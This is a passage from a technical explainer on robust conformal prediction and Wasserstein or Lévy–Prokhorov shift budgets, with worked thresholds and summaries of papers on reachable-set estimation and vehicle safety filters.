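threshold = (1 − α + ρ) quantile of the calibration scores + R.

The movement R allowed to every input raises the threshold, and the fraction ρ that may move anywhere raises the percentile. If ρ is α or more, no finite threshold is high enough, so the method has to include every possible answer. If the engineer states R as a movement of inputs, they have to multiply it by k, the most the score can change per unit of distance.

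Suppose the scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so 10 per cent exceed 2.30. The table gives the threshold that keeps the success rate at 90 per cent under each budget. The W1 and W2 thresholds come from the cut-off rule.

| Budget for changes in the scores | Threshold |
|---|---|
| No shift | 2.30 |
| W-infinity, radius 0.1 | 2.40 |
| R = 0.1 and ρ = 1% | 2.51 |
| W2, radius 0.1 | 3.01 |
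| R = 0.1 and ρ = 5% | 3.10 |
| W1, radius 0.1 | 4.14 |

Higher thresholds let in more wrong answers, so an unnecessarily large budget makes the sets less informative.

Aolaritei and colleagues tested the Lévy–Prokhorov method on MNIST digits and ImageNet photographs, with a 90 per cent target for coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the true answer. They added random noise of up to u to every pixel and replaced a fraction of the labels with neighbouring ones. The three settings ranged from a u of 0.25 with 1 per cent of labels replaced to a u of 1 with 5 per cent replaced. Ordinary conformal prediction fell further below the target as the shift grew, while the Lévy–Prokhorov method and a rival based on the χ²-divergence both kept their coverage. Their sets were about equally large on ImageNet, but the Lévy–Prokhorov sets were much smaller on MNIST.

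This comparison gives the new method an advantage, because the simulated shift has exactly the form that the budget describes. The researchers set ρ to the known fraction of altered labels and R to 2u, whereas they had to tune the χ² radius separately for each shift. They used a factor of 2 because estimating k from the data gave a very loose bound. They found that 2 was enough to keep coverage valid on these data sets, but the theorem guarantees coverage only if 2 is a true upper bound on how fast the score changes.

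A third data set, iWildCam, contains photographs from wildlife cameras. Its shift is natural, because the test images come from cameras in new places, with different backgrounds, lighting and mixes of animals. Nobody knows in advance how much of such a shift is local. Aolaritei and colleagues tried values of R up to 2 and of ρ up to 2 per cent, and found many pairs that reached 90 per cent coverage. Among those pairs, the smallest prediction sets held about 7 of the 182 possible classes. Finding such a pair requires labelled photographs from the new cameras, which an engineer may not have. The researchers leave automatic estimation of R and ρ to future work.

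### Raising the percentile or raising the threshold

The same two corrections also appear when nothing has shifted and the only problem is a small calibration sample. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares conformal prediction, which raises the percentile, with the paper's own Wasserstein method, which adds a radius to the threshold. The Wasserstein method uses order infinity, so its results do not describe W1 or W2.

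Raising the percentile by a small amount *a* raises the threshold by about *a* divided by the density of scores near the threshold. Where scores are sparse, as in a heavy tail, even a small correction to the percentile can therefore raise the threshold a lot. With 1,000 exponential scores and 95 per cent confidence, one version of conformal prediction set an average threshold of 2.80, 22 per cent above the true value of 2.30. The Wasserstein method set 2.48, about 8 per cent above. With 100 scores, that version of conformal prediction gave no finite threshold, and the Wasserstein method gave 2.86.

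These figures come with different guarantees. The conformal threshold is valid for any distribution of independent scores. The proven Wasserstein radius for K scores is (1/m)√(ln(2/β)/(2K)), where m is a lower limit on the density over the whole range of scores and 1 − β is the confidence. The density of an exponential distribution has no positive lower limit, so Long and colleagues tuned the radius in this test, and the proof does not cover the result. A sharper version of conformal prediction needs 29 scores to give a finite threshold, while the version in the test needs 170. Long and colleagues recommend conformal prediction as the default for data that have not shifted.

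If the scores then shift by up to η under W-infinity, both methods add η to their thresholds. Long and colleagues also derive versions of both methods for Lévy–Prokhorov shifts. The choice between conformal prediction and their Wasserstein method therefore concerns sampling error, and the engineer has to decide separately what shift to allow for.

### Reachable sets from sampled trajectories

The order-1 bound, P(d(x) ≤ R) + ε/R, is already used in control engineering. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) proves it for models trained on one source of data and used on another, such as a device designed in a simulator and operated in the real world. P(d(x) ≤ R) is unknown, so the paper replaces it with an upper bound from the training data. This upper bound depends mainly on how many training examples have a failure within R, and it requires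 no separate test set.

Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, apply the theorem to the states that a controlled system can reach, for example the positions and speeds of a vehicle over the next few seconds. The system's equations are unknown, but sample trajectories are available. Each input is a whole trajectory, and a failure is a trajectory that leaves the estimated set at any time step. The method works as follows:

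1. Collect N independent trajectories and add altered copies of each, within a distance R of the original.
2. For each time step, fit a small ball, ellipsoid or zonotope (a symmetric shape with flat sides) around the states at that step, with a penalty for trajectories that stick out.
3. Count the trajectories that have an altered copy on the edge of the sets or outside them.
4. Convert this count into an upper bound on the probability that a change of at most R can push a new trajectory out.
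5. Add ε/R, where ε is the W1 distance by which the distribution of trajectories may shift.

A larger R reduces the last term but increases the count, since larger changes push more trajectories out. The confidence level applies to an R chosen in advance, so an engineer who tries several values and keeps the best has to divide the permitted chance of error among them.

Pantazis and Chong tested the method on a simulated system with two state variables over 25 steps. They fitted the sets to 1,000 trajectories, then drew 3,000 test trajectories whose starting states and disturbances had slightly different averages and about 5 per cent more spread. They gave 0.0243 as an upper bound on the W1 distance between the two distributions. For all three shapes, the share of test trajectories that left the sets was below the theoretical bound.

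The ratio ε/R can easily be the largest term in such a bound. With R = 0.03, the size of the alterations in the paper's first simulation, the ratio would be 81 per cent. Reducing it to 5 per cent requires R = 0.486, which is larger than the standard deviation of either starting coordinate. How much change this R allows depends on the ground cost. If the distance between trajectories is Euclidean over all 26 states, it allows a change of 0.486 in one state or of about 0.095 in every state.

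For a shift that moves all trajectories by similar amounts, a W2 budget would give a much smaller added term. If the W2 distance were also 0.0243 and R were 0.243, the added term would be 10 per cent under W1 but only 1 per cent under W2. Pantazis and Chong warn that the added term can grow considerably for larger shifts unless R changes too.

Training can reduce the other term. When Campi and colleagues included altered copies of the examples in the flight data used to fit a model, its prediction band became 18 per cent wider, but the upper bound on the probability of a failure within R fell by about three quarters, to 2.9 per cent.

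### A safety filter that enlarges the failure set

A safety filter lets a vehicle's normal controller run for as long as possible and switches to a cautious backup before a collision becomes too likely. In *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026) design one for cases where the true distribution of disturbances differs from the one in the simulator. At every time step, the filter simulates many possible futures for each of several switching times. It counts a future as a failure if its safety margin is at most Lε, where L limits how fast the margin can change with the disturbances. It then computes a statistical upper bound on the failure rate for each switching time and picks the latest one whose bound is acceptable.

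The abstract doesn't give the order of its Wasserstein sets, but the definitions specify order infinity, for which the enlargement is valid. The input is the whole sequence of disturbances, together with any error in the obstacle positions the vehicle perceives. Every input within ε of failure has a margin of at most Lε, so the probability of a margin that small is at least P(d(x) ≤ ε), the worst-case failure rate under W-infinity. The filter may overestimate the risk, because an input can have a margin that small and still be further than ε from failure.

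Under a finite order, the same enlargement of the failure region can give a failure rate less than half the worst case. For the ten inputs, enlarging the region by 1 gives a rate of 10 per cent, but the worst case is 25.6 per cent under W2 and 40 per cent under W1. A loose L could hide this error in a particular system, but it is not guaranteed to.

The bound for finite orders suggests that the filter could enlarge the failure set by LR, with R larger than ε, and add (ε/R)^p to the estimated failure rate. If the acceptable rate is 10 per cent, R must exceed 10ε under W1 and about 3.2ε under W2, even if none of the simulated futures fails. A larger margin makes the vehicle more cautious. In one of the paper's simulations, raising the radius from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the time spent under the backup controller from 21 to 33 per cent and the time to reach the goal from 7.6 to 10.1 seconds.

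The main comparison uses a simulated car that cannot stop and has to steer around two obstacles. Over 25 starting positions, the new filter was safe in 96 per cent of runs and the best of four rivals in 28 per cent. For two of the rivals, Cherenson and colleagues counted runs in which the method found no solution as unsafe, so an unsafe run was not necessarily a crash. They created the shift by moving each disturbance sample by at most the radius. The experiment therefore confirms that the filter works when its W-infinity assumption holds, but does not test it against a few large disturbances.

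In the racing-car simulation, the filter, with a radius of 0.25, raised the share of successful half laps from 76 to 92 per cent. But the true disturbances included errors of up to 2 in the perceived track boundary, which the filter's simulated futures left out. Unless the ground cost scales these errors down, the true distribution lies well outside the ball, and the filter's guarantee cannot explain the improvement. About 62 per cent of the errors exceed 0.25, so a Lévy–Prokhorov budget with R = 0.25 would need a ρ of at least 62 per cent to include them.
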